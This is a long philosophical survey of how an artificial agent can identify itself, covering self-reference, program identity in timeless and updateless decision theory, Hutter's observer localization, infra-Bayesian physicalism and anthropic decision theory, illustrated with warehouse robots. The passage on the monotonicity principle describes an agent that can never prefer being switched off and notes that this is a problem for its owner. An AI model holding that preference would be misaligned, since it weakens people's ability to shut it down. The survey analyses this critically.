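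Ismael and Pollock call this design brittle. If the robot discovers that nothing fits the description, it loses its grounds for everything it has perceived, because it recorded the location of each object relative to a robot that does not exist. They conclude that a general-purpose robot needs an "I" that does not stand for any description. This symbol has to appear in the robot's goals, its reports of what it is trying to do, and its memories of what happened when it tried. The robot can then combine all three. For example, it can infer that since it recharged yesterday by backing up to a socket, it can do so again.

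They then ask what the symbol refers to. Imagine an agent spread around a room. It sees through cameras in the corners of the ceiling, and a box of electronics on the ceiling does its thinking and controls robot hands on small carts by radio. The agent can find out which hands it controls by comparing the movements it feels with the movements it sees. It needs no belief about its own location. Technicians replace the hands every night, yet the agent remembers forming plans and carrying them out over several days, so its "I" does not refer to the hands. "I" might refer to the box, but if the box counts as part of the agent because the agent cannot work without it, it is hard to say why the city's power station does not count too.

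On this account, the symbol works equally well whether or not it refers to anything. Ismael and Pollock call the view that there are no selves "nolipsism". They find the argument for it strong but do not endorse it, because people's built-in rules of reasoning do not allow anyone to conclude "I do not exist".

If they are right about the symbol's role, a builder can install it with the rules for using it and leave the metaphysical questions open. But the agent does need some beliefs about the box. Unless it knows that its thinking depends on the electronics on the ceiling, it has no reason to avoid sending its hands to pull them down. It can know this without deciding whether the box is part of itself. The same is true of the power station, because the agent can protect each thing in proportion to what it would lose without that thing.

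### Acting without "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that an agent needs even the symbol "I". In their example, a man called François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes the beliefs "I am François" and "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever offer one without "I". François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks, so François ducks. They are arguing against the claim that such explanations must always be incomplete, which a single possible counterexample would refute.

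Cappelen and Dever describe several ways an agent could act without first-person beliefs. In one, the agent forms intentions about many people and things but has an "action inventory", a limited range of actions it can perform. An intention that matches an item in the inventory produces an action, and any other intention has no effect. Cappelen and Dever introduced this model in their book *The Inessential Indexical*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the agent need not think about the inventory or be aware of the match. In another version, a helpful god observes the beliefs and desires of an agent named François and moves him under the table. In a third, an absent-minded chief executive has assistants who monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one. A critic might object that the god and the assistants need first-person beliefs to do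 this. Cappelen and Dever reply that François and the executive would still act without any.

In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are some in the sense he originally had in mind. But Cappelen and Dever's reply seems good enough against the claim that every possible agent must have them. It helps a builder less, because the builder has to provide whatever the god or the assistants provide. A warehouse planner could reason entirely about "machine 7", and machine 7 would turn left because the planner's cables lead only to that machine. The cables would then determine which machine is the planner's own. If a technician moves the planner's computer to machine 8, it will keep planning for machine 7 while its commands drive machine 8 into the shelves. It has no belief about which machine it moves that it could correct.

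A planner also has to choose which plans to consider. Cappelen and Dever's demigod Semiramis can put a beer on the table just by intending it, but cannot do the same with a biscuit on the sideboard. They point out that she needs no beliefs about her limits. She could intend things indiscriminately and see what happens, or electric shocks could train her not to form intentions about biscuits. A planner could learn in the same way which of its plans have any effect. Until then, it would waste much of its effort on plans for machines it does not control.

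The question of when a pointer in the wiring stops being enough is similar to one about places, which *Me, Again* (Ismael, 2010) answers with an example from Perry. The people of Z-land never travel or talk to outsiders. Their weather forecasters say "rain tomorrow" without naming a place, and everyone knows to take an umbrella. Once they start to travel or hear forecasts from other countries, they have to ask where it will rain and where they are.

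A robot with a single camera on its front is in the same position as a Z-lander. The observation "crate two metres ahead" is enough for it to brake, even though the observation doesn't specify who the crate is ahead of. If a second robot in a different aisle starts sharing its observations by radio and reports a crate two metres ahead, the first robot will brake for that crate too, unless it records the source of each report and knows which source is itself.

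### A belief that is about oneself because of what it does

Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, set out a simple design for a robot that can form and revise this sort of link. They first object that Lewis explains a belief about oneself as the self-ascription of a property without explaining what makes an ascription a self-ascription. In their view, a belief counts as being about oneself because of its role in triggering action. This reverses the usual explanation, which is that the belief triggers action because it has some special first-person quality.

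The robot keeps a file on every object it knows about, containing its beliefs and goals about the object. When it comes to believe that two files concern the same object, it links them, and everything in one then counts as being in the other. One file is headed "Designated Agent". Whenever the robot's reasoning ends with an instruction for some agent, the robot checks whether that agent's file is linked to the Designated Agent file. If it is, the robot sends the instruction along an internal channel and its own body carries it out. If it isn't, the robot broadcasts the instruction for someone else to follow.

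In Perry's supermarket, this robot sees the sugar and opens a file on the messy shopper, with the objective that this shopper should fix the sack. It sees a man in a loud shirt in a mirror, notices that he is the one spilling sugar, and links his file to the messy shopper's. So far, all it can do is call out to him. To check whether it is the man in the mirror, it sends the instruction "wave arm" along the internal channel. The man waves, so the robot links his file to the Designated Agent file. The instruction to fix the sack now goes to its own hands. This one link changes the robot's belief from "that man is making a mess" to "I am making a mess", and its goal from getting somebody else to fix the sack to fixing it itself.

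Molyneux and Teller say their account does more than repeat the familiar observation that beliefs about oneself lead to action, because it specifies the connection: which file controls the internal channel, how other files become linked to it, and what evidence justifies a link. They admit the model is far too simple to describe human beings. It does show that the word "I" is unnecessary, since Tarzan can say "Tarzan hungry" and go to find food. Perry later came to a similar view, and they quote him as writing that what is needed is "the function that the first person performs".

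This brings the two sides of the dispute about "I" closer together. Cappelen and Dever's action inventory and Molyneux and Teller's special file both connect a plan to a body, and neither requires a special word. Whether the special file is called a first-person belief makes no difference to a builder. The useful difference is that a robot with the file can test and change the link between plan and body. If a technician moves its computer to another machine, the robot can try to wave an arm, see which machine responds, and continue its plan.

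If a second robot with the same software runs the test at the same moment, both wave and neither learns which one it is, though they could avoid this by each waiting a random interval first. The test also identifies only the arm that the planner moves. The agent with its electronics on the ceiling could wave every hand in the room without learning that its planner runs in the box above them.

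## Whether physics can tell an agent what it is

A planner can learn which body it moves by waving an arm, but not which program it runs. Which program it runs matters in timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed and which is closely related to updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, including the output of every other copy and simulation of that computation. Robin Hanson objected that nobody can reason this way, because no physical object corresponds to a unique program.

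Saying that an object runs a program means dividing its physical state into a program and its data, and Hanson pointed out that there are a great many ways to do this. At one extreme, every object in the universe runs the same program, the laws of physics, and its data are the arrangement of its particles. An agent should then choose as if it controlled every object there is. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is a separate program with no data, and an agent should choose as if it controlled nothing but itself.

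### One robot, two programs

Less extreme divisions also lead to different choices. Suppose robots 7 and 8 reach the junction together, and the short corridor is still wide enough for only one. Their disks hold identical files except for one line giving the robot's serial number.

If the serial number is data, both robots run the same program, which receives a 7 in one robot and an 8 in the other. The program can choose a rule that assigns a different move to each number. The best rule sends one robot down each corridor, and together they earn an expected 5.9 + 5 = 10.9 points.

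If the serial number is part of the program, the robots run two different programs, and robot 7 has no reason to think that its choice determines what robot 8 does. If each is confident enough that the other will take the long corridor, they jam as before and earn nothing.

The disks are the same in both cases. An engineer could examine every transistor without finding anything that determines whether the serial number is program or data. If robot 7 went to Hanson's extreme and took the laws of physics as its program, the crate would be running that program too. The robot could then "choose" that the crate is somewhere else and expect eight points.

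Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a more radical version of the problem in the philosophy of mind. They argued that, with enough freedom in labelling physical states, almost any object implements almost any computation, so that even a wall could be running a word processor. The usual reply is that a real implementation must also give the right outputs for inputs it never happens to receive, and a wall does not. Some ambiguity remains even under this requirement. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high computes AND if high stands for 1, but OR if high stands for 0, and both descriptions are correct for every possible input. Hanson's problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the labels, because robot 7's disk holds the same ones and zeros whichever way we divide it.

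### Replies to Hanson

One participant suggested that the agent's designer could supply the division between program and data, just as the designer supplies its prior probabilities and goals, and said that in most decision problems one division is intuitively obvious. Hanson answered that it rarely seemed obvious to him, and asked which part of him was program and which part was data. Somebody else offered two clear cases, though neither helps to classify a serial number. If you are pushed off a cliff, you fall as a crash dummy would, so the fall belongs to the data. If you write down a plan and then carry it out with your own muscles, your behaviour belongs to the program.

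Designers know how they divided up a robot's files, and according to another reply this is enough for any agent that people will actually build. But designers divide files for their own convenience, for example so that a technician can update every robot at once, and many programming languages have no firm line between code and data. Another objection was to relying on priors in general. A theorist who answered every question about games with "do whatever is best given your prior over the opponent's moves" would never have discovered Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

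Another proposal defined the program as everything that the agent fully controls and holds constant across all the situations in the problem, and the data as everything else. In a repeated game, the program is a complete strategy that the player memorises before the first round, and the data are what the player has seen since. For a company facing a market, the program is whatever determines the company's behaviour. If office politics matters, the program covers only one employee, and if that employee procrastinates, it covers only part of that employee's mind. The participant who proposed this accepted that it makes "program" a feature of how people reason about an object rather than of the object itself.

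The rule works for the two robots because the serial number varies between them and so counts as data. But it works only if the problem is set for both robots. If someone sets it for robot 7 alone, the number is constant and counts as part of the program, and the jam returns.

Hanson demanded a normative theory of identity, and his critics replied that causal decision theory needs one too. One of them said the same of every decision theory, because each starts from some division of the world into things and events with payoffs attached. This is a fair defence against the charge that timeless decision theory is unusually arbitrary, but it does not meet Hanson's demand. He accepted that a description of human behaviour might depend on how people happen to identify themselves, but he did not think that was enough for a theory of how agents *should* act.

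Yudkowsky argued that an agent does not have to decide which other systems count as the same program as itself. Suppose someone types 3 + 3 into a pocket calculator and it displays 6. We can take this as a fact about the sum of 3 and 3, the product of 2 and 3, or the behavior of a certain transistor diagram. Each interpretation supports conclusions about other calculators, and if the reasoning is sound, the conclusions never conflict. In the same way, an agent can suppose that its decision formula has a certain output and infer what follows about copies, near-copies and predictors.

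Hanson asked for a case in which the division made a difference. A respondent suggested a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players whose programs and data are not quite identical. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The respondent conceded, however, that a player who knew how to infer the opponent's decision from their own would not have to answer Hanson's question.

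Yudkowsky's answer seems the best in the exchange, but it requires robot 7 to work out what robot 8 does if robot 7 takes the short corridor, given that their files differ in one line. To do this, robot 7 would need a general method of reasoning about the outputs of computations that nobody has yet run, including outputs that will turn out to be impossible. Yudkowsky did not have such a method. He called this part of his theory a magic module to remind himself that he did not understand it.

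Such a method would also let an agent account for its copies without identifying with them. The AI researcher Gary Drescher contrasts two versions of timeless decision theory. In the standard version, an agent views itself as an abstract computation with several physical instances, and asks what that computation causes. In the other, the agent views itself as just one of those physical instances, and asks what follows from its choice, including what the other instances do. Robot 7 could then reason correctly about robot 8 while believing that it is only robot 7.

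### Paying for the observer's address

Perhaps a complete theory of the world could tell an agent what it is, which examining one object cannot do, if the theory also had to account for what the agent observes. Hutter (2009) develops this idea in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, starting from a defect in very large theories. Joining the binary forms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on gives the string 11011100101… This string contains every finite sequence of digits, including a complete digital recording of our universe. A very short program can generate the string, which is in a sense a perfect theory of everything. But every other possible future also appears in the string, so it is useless for prediction unless someone knows their own position in it.

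Hutter's remedy is to charge for the position. A complete theory consists of a program q, which generates the universe, and a program s, which takes that universe as input and extracts what one observer sees. The observer might be a video camera on a robot. Among all the pairs that reproduce the observer's record so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest value of

Length(q) + Length(s),

where both lengths are in bits.

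Suppose an astronomer in 1600 has a 900-bit model with the Earth at its centre. Extracting the astronomer's observations from it takes another 50 bits, because the model already describes the sky as it looks from the Earth. A model with the Sun at its centre takes only 500 bits, but needs 200 more to convert positions around the Sun into positions in the sky. The Sun-centred model is better by this measure because its total is 700 bits, compared with 950 for the Earth-centred one. It uses 400 fewer bits to describe the world and 150 more to account for the observer. If either model gets some observations wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections to its total.

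Specifying an observer's location in a large universe adds little to the length of a theory. In *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so a number that picks out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for simulating known physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, and perhaps a tenth of that at its shortest, which is 16,000 bits. The address adds less than 1% to that. For the string of binary numbers, however, the address is as long as a recording of the universe, unless the address itself contains the laws of physics needed to compute the recording. Hutter concludes that including the observer's location is necessary and sufficient to prevent a theory of everything from becoming a theory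 of nothing.

In ordinary cases, the warehouse robot can use this method to work out which camera it sees through from a physical theory and a record of its observations. The candidates for s that describe the camera by the door and the camera by the shelves may differ by a single bit, but they produce different images, and only one of them matches the robot's record.

If both cameras have recorded exactly the same images, both addresses fit the record, and only their lengths can separate them. A typical address among 1,000 machines takes ten bits, but "the first" might take only three. If the robot weighted addresses as AIXI weights programs, it would think itself 128 times as likely to be machine 1 as machine 618. Nothing about the machines supports this. The result depends on how they were numbered, and on the universal machine that Hutter uses to run the programs, since a program's length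 depends on the language it is written in. Switching to another universal machine changes every length by no more than a fixed amount. That hardly matters when a long record separates two theories, but here the record fits both addresses equally well, so a difference of a few bits determines the odds.

The boundary between world and observer is imprecise for a similar reason. Moving code from q to s changes the total very little. In the extreme case, q does almost nothing, and s simulates both the universe and the camera. Hutter uses a similar argument to show that a theory in which every computable universe exists is nearly as good as whichever ordinary theory is correct, because the observer's address can include the ordinary theory. He suggests that the best pair separates objective knowledge, in q, from subjective knowledge, in s. But the total determines that boundary only to within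 a constant number of bits, so Hanson's problem of where to divide a program from its data also applies to dividing the universe from its observer.

Hutter explicitly assumes that an observer's experience is a single sequence of bits, that an objective world exists, that the world and the observer are both computable, and that chance selects the programs for both. He derives the preference for short theories from this last assumption. Among all programs of up to L bits, where L is very large, about 2^(L−20) consist of a given 20-bit program followed by digits that it never reads, and about 2^(L−23) consist of a given 23-bit program padded in the same way. An observer placed at random is therefore about eight times as likely to be in the universe that the shorter program generates. To keep the proof simple, Hutter considers only observers who see their entire universe, so the proof doesn't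 show that short addresses deserve the same preference as short laws.

A planner also needs more than the program s, which extracts observations but has nothing to do with actions. A robot that has found its camera this way, for example, must still find its wheels.

### Searching the world for one's own program

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, an agent looks for places where its program is running. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained one motive for the theory to Filan with the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. Suppose the AI's hypotheses are about its camera images, as AIXI's are. Adding the clause "and once all the pixels are black, a constant of nature changes" to a hypothesis takes only a few bits, because "all the pixels are black" is a simple event in an image. A physicist would dismiss the idea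 because, in terms of particles, a towel over one particular camera is a very complicated event, and a law of nature that mentioned it would be extremely contrived.

Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore describes the world impersonally. Each of its hypotheses covers both the physical history of the universe and the output of every program on some long list. Mathematics determines these outputs, but an agent with limited computing power has to treat most of them as unknown. The two parts of the hypothesis depend on each other. If a computer in the warehouse is about to display the result of a long calculation, the number on the screen will match the output of the program.

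The central operation, the bridge transform, takes a hypothesis of this kind and adds a part that specifies the facts about program outputs that the physical world determines. The idea is to compare what the physical world would look like if a program output 0 with what it would look like if the program output 1. If there would be a difference, the world is running the program. Otherwise, there is no evidence that it is.

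Some cases fall in between. Suppose a warehouse lamp is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1 if a program outputs 0, but red with probability 0.2 and green with probability 0.8 if it outputs 1. The two forecasts share a probability of 0.2 on red and 0.1 on green, or 0.3 in total. That shared 0.3 does not depend on the program, so the bridge transform allows a probability of up to 0.3 that the world is not running it. If the forecasts had no overlap, the program would certainly be running.

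To find itself, the agent applies this test to its own program, which takes the agent's history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It first supposes that its program responds to a red room by outputting the action of lifting the left hand, and then supposes that the program outputs lifting the right hand instead. If the hypothesis implies a different physical world in each case, then under that hypothesis something is running the program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

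For the delivery robot, the input might be the view at the junction, and the difference might be which way some wheels turn. The robot doesn't need its map to label one of the machines as itself. Hutter's s locates only a camera, but this test connects the program's input to the effects of its choices.

The test does not count copies. If robots 7 and 8 run the same program on the same inputs, the hypothesis implies that the robot's program is running with those inputs, and there is no further fact about which machine the robot is. Kosoy thinks this is right. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is less clear how many copies there are when the servers sit side by side, or when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic-ray errors. Anyone counting copies would also have to decide whether a computer with thicker wires contains more of them.

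### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

A Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to each possibility. In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by the distribution under which that plan does worst. The bridge transform requires this inability to settle on one probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

To see why, suppose a lamp is green whatever a certain program outputs, so the lamp is no evidence that the program is running. The bridge transform detects this by changing the program's output in the agent's hypothesis while leaving the lamp alone, then checking whether the hypothesis allows the result. Suppose first that the agent has no settled probability for the output, so its set of distributions includes everything from "certainly 0" to "certainly 1". Changing every 1 to a 0 gives "certainly 0", which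 is already in the set, so the program might not be running.

Now suppose the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half. Changing every 1 to a 0 again gives "certainly 0", but this time the hypothesis does not allow it. The bridge transform therefore treats the program as running, even though the lamp is unrelated to it. With ordinary probabilities, as Kosoy puts it, more or less every program is always running. The universe also always counts as running any computation whose result is already known, such as 2 + 2.

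This means the agent has to leave the probabilities of its own future actions unsettled in order to search for its own program or compare the actions it might take. For example, if a robot had learned that it stops at the ramp half the time, using that figure in the bridge transform would invalidate the test.

### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that one is not. A description of the warehouse in terms of crates and corridors may miss programs that appear in a description in terms of atoms, and the atomic description may itself be a rough version of a finer one. The agent must always allow that any given program is running at some level it has not yet described. Since it judges plans by the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, there is no point in its wanting a program not to run.

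Kosoy and Appel therefore adopt the monotonicity principle, under which an agent may never regard an outcome as worse because more programs run in it. Kosoy told Filan that this is "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". The agent's preferences are only about programs, so if one program amounts to a happy life and another to the life of someone who wishes not to exist, the agent can't want the first to run and the second to stop. It must rank the destruction of everything as the worst outcome. A selfish agent must rank its own death last, and can never be worse off because another copy of itself exists.

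Suppose the delivery robot cares only about its own experiences, and only two are possible, a clear corridor and a jam. Under the monotonicity principle, it can prefer the clear corridor to the jam but can never prefer being switched off to sitting in the jam, which is a problem for an owner who may need to switch it off.

Human preferences seem to violate the principle, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest several explanations. People may not be consistent physicalists, because evolution gave them no reason to be. The mathematics may be wrong, but the simplest fix, which assumes that nothing runs beyond what a hypothesis requires, gives inconsistent results for rough and detailed descriptions of the same world. An agent that seems to prefer death may be giving some probability to an afterlife, since it has never observed its own death.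 Or perhaps agents should accept the principle. None of these options is satisfying, and the principle is a lot to accept in return for a method that lets an agent find itself.

The agent's preferences are about programs because preferences about physical objects would need rules for translating particles into paperclips or parcels, and the theory was meant to remove such rules. The agent therefore does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it, so a delivery robot of this kind would value a simulated delivery as much as a real one.

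### What the bridge transform takes for granted

Given a hypothesis and a program, the bridge transform derives where the program is running, with which inputs, and what its outputs change. Kosoy notes that an agent can obtain its own source code by quining, a standard programming technique. That does not answer Hanson, because the source code is already separate from the history it works on. The programmer has already decided which program the robot is, and the bridge transform locates that program. If the serial number is in robot 7's source code, the bridge transform searches for a program that only robot 7 runs, but if the number is among the inputs, it searches for one that both robots run.

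The theory also needs a rule about which runs of the program count. Someone might run the robot's program with a forged log of deliveries it never made. If the robot had to take responsibility for its choices in such runs, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn anything with confidence. Kosoy and Appel's agent takes responsibility for a choice only if the world has also run its program at every earlier point in the same history. They adopted this rule because learning would be impossible without something like it. No law of physics distinguishes a run with a real log from one with a forged log.

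Within these limits, the bridge transform makes some progress on the many-computations problem. It excludes the wall, because nothing about the wall would be different if the word processor gave a different output. It also handles the circuit that computes both AND and OR, since the voltages settle facts about both. It is less clear whether the transform overcomes Oesterheld's doubt that such links can be objective. It operates on a hypothesis, and any mathematical fact the hypothesis takes for granted automatically counts as physically settled. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether two rational agents would have to agree about which programs are running.

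They proved that, for ordinary causal environments with a fixed boundary like Alexei's, the theory evaluates policies the same way the standard approach does. When Kosoy spoke to Filan, they had not proved any guarantee about how well the agent learns, though she expected simple ones to hold. For example, an agent that can find out by experiment which universe it is in, without losing anything, should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

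### Starting from the agent's state

Hutter and Kosoy both begin with a physical world and look for the agent inside it. Mueller (2017) instead begins with the observer's experience and shows how an external world could emerge from it, a theory now known as algorithmic idealism. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* addresses what an observer should expect to experience after learning that a computer is going to simulate her, and why the laws of physics are simple and computable.

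The basic object in the theory is the observer's state, which we can think of as a string of bits recording everything the observer perceives and remembers. A single law gives the chance of each possible next state. Roughly, a next state is more likely if a shorter program can generate it together with the states before it.

Suppose a robot's states so far are thirty entries of "corridor clear". A ten-bit program might print "clear" forever. A program that prints "blocked" as the thirty-first entry has to store the number thirty, which might take eight more bits. The first continuation has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of the second, so if these are the only two programs, the probability that the robot sees "clear" next is about 99.6%.

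AIXI does the same calculation, but its weights are an agent's beliefs about an environment that exists independently, whereas in Mueller's theory the weights are fundamental chances. An observer whose states continue to follow a simple program will find that its experience fits an external world with simple laws. Physics is then a result of the theory, and the agent never has to locate itself in the world, because the theory starts from the agent's state.

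*Law without law* (2017), the longer companion paper, applies this to the Boltzmann brain problem in cosmology. If the universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations may produce vast numbers of short-lived brains with memories like ours, far more than there are ordinary people. Judging by numbers alone, each of us is probably one of these brains and about to dissolve. Mueller argues that the numbers are irrelevant because an observer's future depends on which continuation of its states is simplest, and a continuation of orderly experience is simpler than a sudden collapse into noise. He applies the same rule to copied and simulated observers, without first asking where each copy is.

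A stranger consequence is that the chances an outside observer calculates for a simulated creature can differ from the creature's own. The observer calculates them from the rules of the simulation, while the creature's own chances come from the law about its states. For example, the simulation might usually show the creature waking up the next morning, even though the creature itself is unlikely to experience the corresponding state. *Law without law* calls such creatures "probabilistic zombies".

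Mueller does not present the theory as a theory of everything, and says that it predicts its own limitations. Like Hutter's, it depends on a choice of universal machine to define simplicity. It also takes the law about states as a postulate. The theory avoids the problem of finding the agent from the agent's own point of view, but not from an onlooker's. To compare the two sets of chances for a simulated creature, an onlooker needs a function that extracts the creature's states from the simulation. The function might read the information in the creature's brain and add an entry to its history each time that information changes. Whoever writes the function has to decide which part of the simulation is the brain. An onlooker who also included the creature's notebook would get a different history, and so a different observer, from the same simulation.

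## Choosing an identity because it is useful

Robots 7 and 8 earn more at the junction if they count the serial number as data rather than as part of the program. Nothing on their disks determines which it is, so their designer could pick the division that earns more. The general idea is that an agent should define itself in whichever way leads it to do best. On this view, "I am both robots" is something like a setting, which an engineer can choose well or badly. Hanson's complaint that no object corresponds to a unique program then matters less, because the engineer isn't looking for a unique one.

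### Two button problems

Caspar Oesterheld devised two problems that show how much can depend on the choice. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing agent 1's button creates 1 unit of value, while pressing agent 2's destroys 50. The agent deciding whether to press is certain that agent 1 is an instance of her but less sure about agent 2. If agent 2 is also an instance of her, she might be agent 2.

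Let p be her probability of being agent 2. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her own press would cause, so pressing is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p. If agent 2 does not count as a possible "me", p is 0 and pressing is worth 1. If agent 2 does count, and nothing in the room indicates which agent she is, p is one half and pressing is worth −24.5. She presses only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%.

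An evidential agent can ignore p here. Suppose the two agents are so alike that one presses only when the other does. If she presses, she can conclude that the other agent does too, and that outcome is worth −49 whichever agent she is.

One Button Per World has the same payoffs, but the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. Suppose the worlds are initially equally likely. If the agent in world 2 counts as an instance of the one deciding, both worlds remain possible, and pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5 under either theory. If the agent in world 2 does not count, the one deciding can infer that world 1 is real, because she exists and could not be anyone in world 2. Pressing is then worth 1. This time the evidential agent presses too, because she no longer believes there is another agent whose choice is correlated with hers.

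### A stand-in that touches nothing

Oesterheld doubts that any fact settles whether agent 2 runs the same program as agent 1, so he looked for a way to decide without asking. One option is to say that a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. His main objection is that two processes can share every output and still work quite differently. Insertion sort puts a list in order by taking one item at a time and sliding it into place among those it has already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and interleaves the results. Both turn any list into the same ordered list, but for a thousand items in random order insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000. In Oesterheld's terms the two have very different "subjective experiences", and a definition based on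 outputs misses the difference. (He has a smaller complaint too. The dependence between two uncertain quantities does not reduce to a single number, so "to the extent" has no obvious measure.)

How much the sorting example matters depends on what the identity is used for. Someone who expects to wake up as one of two processes has reason to care how each works internally. A planner deciding whether to press a button only needs to know what else will change if its output changes, so for that decision it can treat two processes with the same outputs as interchangeable.

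In Oesterheld's proposal, the agent still uses the correlations but no longer searches for instances of itself. It adds an imaginary, non-physical stand-in for itself to every world it considers. The stand-in has no effect on anything. The agent then reasons as if it were certainly the stand-in, and works out what it would learn about the physical world from the stand-in choosing each action. Oesterheld calls the stand-in a logical zombie and does not claim that it exists.

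In One Button Per Agent, a press by the stand-in is evidence that both physical agents press, so the agent leaves the button alone without asking whether agent 2 is "her". Worlds that contain only rocks cannot affect the comparison between actions, however probable they are, because the stand-in's choice is correlated with nothing in them. The stand-in doesn't work for causal decision theory, at least in its usual form, because it causes nothing and every action would therefore be worth the same. A causal agent takes responsibility for agent 2's button only if it believes that it might be agent 2.

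One Button Per World shows the drawback of this proposal. The stand-in is present in both worlds by construction, so the agent can never infer from its own existence that world 2 is not real. Suppose the machine in world 2 comes from another manufacturer and runs different software, and a press by the stand-in makes a press by that machine only 10 percentage points more likely. Pressing is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 = −2, so the agent refrains. It refrains even if it can tell from the maker's name on its arm that it is in world 1, where pressing would have gained a unit and harmed nobody. Oesterheld concedes that ignoring one's own existence this way is often counterintuitive, and he was unsure what to make of the proposal. He also mentions the possibility of keeping ordinary evidential decision theory and counting as oneself anything that could be oneself.

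### All the copies at once

A commenter told Oesterheld that updateless decision theory already took this approach. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes the attitude behind it as "You're all your copies at once." An agent that wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday can act as if no fact settled the question. It gives each possible world a weight that never changes. For each output its program could give to the present input, it multiplies each world's value by that world's weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the output with the highest total. If the program never receives that input in some world, and nothing else there depends on its answer, that world adds the same amount to every total. The agent can therefore ignore that world without judging it improbable.

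Fixed weights lead to some strange choices. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after it has seen the coin land heads and knows it will get nothing back. Causal and evidential agents refuse at that point, although the reference entry *updateless decision theory* notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

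The updateless agent avoids the question "which one am I?", but it still has to know which program it is. It has its own source code and needs a way to find what depends on that code in each world, a job Yudkowsky left to his magic module. Its preferences also never refer to "me". Wei Dai's agent ranks the ways whole worlds can unfold. It may care more about machine 7 than machine 8, but then it does so from the start and from every position, including machine 8's. It cannot favour whichever machine it turns out to be. Dai lists this among the theory's open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). People do seem to favour whoever they turn out to be, but the theory assumes that the agent has no such preferences.

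### What a coupon is worth to Sleeping Beauty

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows what happens when preferences do mention "me". Its main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart.

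Philosophers usually ask what probability Beauty should give to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" answer one half, because she always knew that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Armstrong leaves this question open and supposes that at each awakening a machine offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He then works out the most she should pay for it.

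If she cares only about some cause, such as making paperclips, she spends all her money on it. She will decide the same way at every awakening, so if she buys at price x, she buys once on heads and twice on tails. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound, as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average welfare of her separate awakenings, the two purchases on tails count as one. Her expected gain is then ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, so she should buy only below 50p, as a halfer would. If the average also includes ten bystanders, the limit rises to about 65p, and it approaches two thirds of a pound as the number of bystanders grows.

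Selfish agents are harder to deal with. Suppose that instead of waking people, the experimenters create one person on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. A "physically selfish" Beauty cares only about her own body, so she loses nothing if only Snow White exists and loses the price of a coupon. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty counts anyone with her mind as herself when there is only one such person, so Snow White's loss on heads is her own. On tails, when both exist, each kind of Beauty counts only her own winnings.

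| What the agent values | Expected gain at price £x | Buys below |
|---|---|---|
| A single cause | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of everyone | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Itself, as one particular body | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Itself, as whichever copy exists on heads | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

All five agents agree about the coin, the rooms and the coupon. The two selfish agents describe their goal in the same words, but they pay different prices because they mean different things by "myself".

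These calculations assume exact copies. For agents that only resemble each other, Armstrong introduces the self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' choices are related that comes true if both agents hold it. For example, if both robots at the junction believe "we will take the same corridor", each expects 0 points from the short corridor and 5 from the long one. Both take the long one, so the belief is true. If both believe "we will take different corridors", each expects 5.9 points from the short corridor and 5 from the long one. Both take the short one, so the belief is false.

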